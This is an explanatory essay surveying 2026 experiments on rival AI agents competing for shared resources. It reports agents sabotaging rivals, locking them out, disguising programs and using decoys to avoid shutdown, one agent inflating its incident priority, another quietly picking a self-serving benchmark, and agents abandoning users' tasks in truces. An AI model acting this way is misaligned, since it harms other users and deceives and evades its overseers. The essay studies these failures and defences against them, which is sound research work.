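In August 2026 Anthropic published a test inspired by agent behavior it had seen in real deployments. Three copies of the same Claude model shared a server running a Python application. Each copy had to convert the application to a different programming language, so they couldn't all succeed. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* (송, 2026) lists six models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

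The agents were only following their own instructions, but they kept interfering with one another's work. Every model soon noticed the interference, quickly assumed it was deliberate, and began to sabotage its rivals. Agents locked one another out of the server, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own programs to protect them.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was unresolved after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually resolved the conflict within two hours.

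The 98% figure measures how the runs ended, not whether the agents attacked one another. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Other agents apologised in notes they left on the server. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "behaved badly" with a hidden program.

A truce can also leave the users worse off. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which programming language made the application run best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The agent working in Rust proposed a measure that Rust would probably win on, called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and took care not to look as if it had searched for a favourable measure.

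The server was close to a worst case under the payoff test. Only one language could win, the agents had enough control of the server to disable their rivals with almost no effort, and there was no penalty for doing so. But nobody told the agents to attack or suggested a method, and their instructions didn't reward them for another agent's failure.

### Putting sabotage on the menu

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It tested whether agents would set back a rival when they could easily do so. Two copies of a model each had to prepare a software release using the same small pool of machines. Each agent was responsible only for its own release, but the system also let it cancel or restart the other's, which would make the rival lose its work.

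Under one reward rule, an agent's pay depended only on its own score. Under the other, it received

50 + (own score − rival's score)/2

Suppose an agent is going to score 0 and its rival 100, which would give the agent a reward of 0. If it wrecks the rival's release, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50, although its own release is no closer to being finished. Lazear described the same incentive in firms that pay workers for doing better than their colleagues.

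Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included acting on the rival's release, and whether the list explained the effect of doing so. The table shows the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Reward | Interference on the list? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
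| Own score | Yes, with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Lead over rival | Yes | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Lead over rival | Yes, with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The competitive reward made interference much more common, but only when interference was listed as an option. When it wasn't listed, no agent interfered, even though the tool for doing so still worked. The one exception was in a smaller test involving a queue of security incidents, where one of ten GLM-5 runs interfered. In 88% of the interference cases in the release test, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the rival.

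This seems to conflict with the server test, where every model came up with sabotage even though nobody had listed it as an option. Anthropic's agents could run almost any command, had four hours, and kept finding their work undone, while Kanchi's agents had a short task and a rival that was merely ahead of them. Agents may turn to sabotage when somebody presents it as an option or when they believe they are under attack, but no experiment has separated these causes.

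Kanchi also tested two ways of stopping the interference, in a version of the security queue where both agents had enough time to finish. One was a simple program that refused any action on a rival's incident, and the other was a second AI model that approved or rejected each action. Without protection, the rival missed its deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With either defence, the rival missed its deadline in at most one run.

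The remaining missed deadline instead resulted from an agent exaggerating the seriousness of its own incident, which moved it ahead of its rival in the queue. Neither defence stopped this, because the agent had changed only its own entry. Users of shared clusters do much the same thing when they mark every task as urgent. A market operator that stopped agents from tampering with each other's accounts could still have to deal with agents that lie about their own needs.

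### Why copies of a model make the same choice

Agents can also get in each other's way without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

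The agents sent about 20,500 requests for each accepted job, roughly twice as many as the British booking site received for each driving test taken. They were trying to get their own jobs through, so this is crowding, as when customers repeatedly check a cloud provider for a free GPU.

Copies of the same model are especially likely to crowd one another because they tend to have the same idea at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a computer game, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch (working copy) of the code. In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

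Copies of a language model that receive the same input assign the same probability to each possible response. If a model chooses one option 99% of the time, nine copies choosing separately will all pick it in about 91% of cases. People in the same position usually differ more, because they have different experiences and habits.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured the losses from this underuse. In the main part of their experiment, nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so a good split would complete eight of the nine jobs. All the agents had seen proof that A, which had been out of service, was working again.

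Four of the five models sent nearly every valid request to A, leaving B idle, and completed about six jobs. An agent that chose A with the others had a two-in-three chance of success, but switching to B would have guaranteed it. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most jobs to the smaller server instead and completed 4.9.

The agents couldn't see each other's choices, so they weren't copying one another. Telling two of the models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, how many agents were competing didn't help much, and Haiku still chose A every time. Even if every agent had chosen A at random with the best possible probability, 74%, they would have completed only 7.4 jobs on average, because too many agents would sometimes have chosen the same server by chance.

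Giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, worked surprisingly well for some models:

| Jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The same numbers appeared equally often in the last two columns, and Sol and Gemini chose A almost equally often in both, so the improvement came from the agents in a group no longer having identical inputs. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "symmetry trap" and finds that identical agents acting at the same time without communicating also fail to converge when they need to.

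In a market, agents working for different people would have different instructions and histories, and many would run on different models. Anthropic expects these agents to vary more than its test agents did, but less than people would. If thousands of assistants learn that a hotel has released rooms, many may request the same room in the same second. Agents that request the same thing more often also have more chances to interfere with one another, although Ezaki and colleagues gave their agents no way to do so.

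### Scarcity among seven small models

Different models can also crowd one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models compete repeatedly for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at once. All seven were far weaker than today's assistants. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. Each agent knew how many had tried in recent rounds, but not how many the resource could serve.

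Johnson varied four things separately:

- "Nature" was whether the agents ran on different models.
- "Nurture" was whether they adjusted their behavior after winning or losing.
- "Culture" was whether they formed groups with similar habits, which Johnson calls tribes.
- The fourth was how scarce the resource was.

The effects of using different models, learning and forming groups depended on how many agents the resource could serve. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, a population with different models and learning overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. When it could serve more than about 60%, the same population almost never overloaded it. Groups made overloads less common when the resource was scarce and slightly more common when it was plentiful. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither. Either group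 can use a resource that serves four agents without overloading it, but would overload one that serves only two.

"Sophistication" in the title means diversity, learning and the formation of groups, not a more capable model. The comparison also favored the simplest population, whose agents decided at random whether to try for the resource. Johnson set their chance of trying to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. With two places for seven agents, each tried with a probability of 2/7, which by my calculation would produce an overload in about 32% of rounds. None of the agents knew the capacity, but the simplest agents' odds already reflected it, while the others had to guess.

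Johnson also reports that when only one agent could use the resource, one type of agent in the population with groups won 84.2% of the time, even though the overload rate was 91.5%. An agent also counted as winning if it held back in a round when too many others tried. At least 75 of those 84 percentage points must have come from holding back, so the figure doesn't show that agents benefited from trying to take a scarce resource. The agents also had no way to interfere with a particular rival.

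Scarcity doesn't hurt every agent. When *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to a group of competing agents, the larger models dropped out sooner, but three small ones stayed active to the end. In the version that encouraged cooperation, two of the agents became more efficient when jobs were scarce, perhaps because a shorter list made the good jobs easier to spot.

### Price wars and false identities

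Unlike the server test, *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) has prices, profits and bankruptcies. It simulated two markets. In one, five firms run by copies of the same model sold an identical product for a year. Each unit cost a firm $1. Each customer compared the prices of a few firms and bought from the cheapest.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
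|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

Gemini's firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and GPT 5.4's followed a similar pattern. The survivors then charged more than three times what the product cost them. Selling at a loss makes sense only if it drives rivals out, so it would count as interference by the usual test. But the agents may have matched each other's prices without thinking ahead. The simulation also took 5% of each firm's cash every day, so no firm could save up for a long price war. The results show that driving rivals out can be profitable for the survivor, but they don't show that any agent planned it.

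The firms in *Agent Bazaar* undercut one another and could not exchange messages. AI agents in Anthropic's pricing game and in Vending-Bench Arena, which could often message each other, agreed on price floors. Telling the *Agent Bazaar* firms never to sell below cost helped when customers saw only one price. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt even if every firm had this instruction. Each setting had only three runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

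In the second market, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest owner controlled three, six or nine of the sellers under false identities. The owner described poor cars as good ones and, when buyers' reviews pushed a false seller's reputation below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, replaced that seller with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8. Computer scientists call this use of false identities a Sybil attack. It weakens the penalty side of the payoff test, because a bad reputation matters little to someone who can get a new name for free.

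Even with nine of the twelve sellers, the dishonest owner took only 10–17% of revenue. Buyers became more cautious as false sellers were added, and their bids fell from about ten per round with three false sellers to six with nine. In one test, telling buyers to be sceptical cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30%. The experiment measured how well the fraud works, but because the researchers assigned the false identities, it doesn't show whether an AI agent would think of it.

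### Do more capable models interfere less?

The newest Claude models behaved better than older ones in two of these experiments. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce on the shared server. In Kanchi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in a combined 100 runs, and one Sonnet 5.5 agent called sabotage a "tempting shortcut" that would harm the other participant. In the version of the security queue that stated the effect of interfering, both newer models refused to interfere in all ten of their runs, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of ten.

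The comparison is promising but small. Even with no interference in ten runs, the true rate could be as high as 26%. Interference was also missing from the list in some of the 100 runs, and older models rarely interfered in those runs either. Opus 5.5 sometimes seemed to recognise that it was in a test, which may have affected its behavior.

Capability alone doesn't explain why some agents behave better than others. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, since a more capable model can also use force more quickly. Karten and colleagues gave 20 models a combined score for profits, stability and resistance to fraud, and found that model size didn't predict the score. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.57, while one with 405 billion scored 0.18. Training for the task made a bigger difference, raising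 the score of a model with 9 billion parameters from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of all.

Johnson mentions a check with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the more capable models coordinated worse. But coordinating badly is different from sabotaging a rival, and all three models are much older than Mythos 5. The best reading is that newer Claude models have become less willing to attack rivals, probably because of how Anthropic trains them, and that this is little evidence about other companies' models.

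An incident at Anthropic is a reason for caution even about Mythos 5. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests and behavior, agents working on math problems sometimes started by accident in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with, and used disguises and decoys to avoid being shut down. Anthropic described this as the only instance it had observed. Unlike the server test, the situation wasn't designed to cause a conflict, and the agents needed the same limited resources but didn't have incompatible goals.

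### From a shared server to a market

The server test lacked most of what makes a market. It had no prices, so an agent couldn't pay a rival to give way, whereas assistants competing for a holiday room could do so in the proposal by Google DeepMind researchers. The agents faced no fines and had no reputation to protect after the four hours ended. They also had powers that market participants lack, since a trader can't disable another trader's account on an exchange and a ticket buyer can't delete somebody else's booking.

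Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a real society of agents needs separate goals, shared rules, independent decisions and a large population, and that existing experiments have only some of these. Anthropic's three agents had separate goals and made their own decisions, but they had almost no rules and were far too few to show what thousands would do.

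Some of these differences could make interference more common in markets. Three agents on a server can find out who is attacking them and negotiate, as Mythos 5's did. Agents on a booking site may never learn who their rivals are, so they can't apologise or agree a truce. An agent might also mistake ordinary competition for an attack. If other buyers kept taking the seats it was about to buy, it could conclude that somebody was blocking it and start holding seats in return.

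The job-queue test transfers more directly, because agents don't need to control a server to send 30 requests a second to any website that answers them. A cap on requests would limit the waste, as it would for a cloud provider. Kanchi's work suggests that owners who care about their agent's own result should avoid rewarding it for finishing ahead of a particular competitor.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an AI agent sabotaging a rival in a live market. In the year's best-known incidents, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, but these weren't contests between rival agents. Before the OpenAI incident, according to 송, several of the company's agents had spent days or weeks finding weaknesses in its test system and sharing them with one another. Anthropic said that real deployments inspired the server test, which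 shows that conflicts between agents do happen outside experiments, but it didn't say what those conflicts were over.
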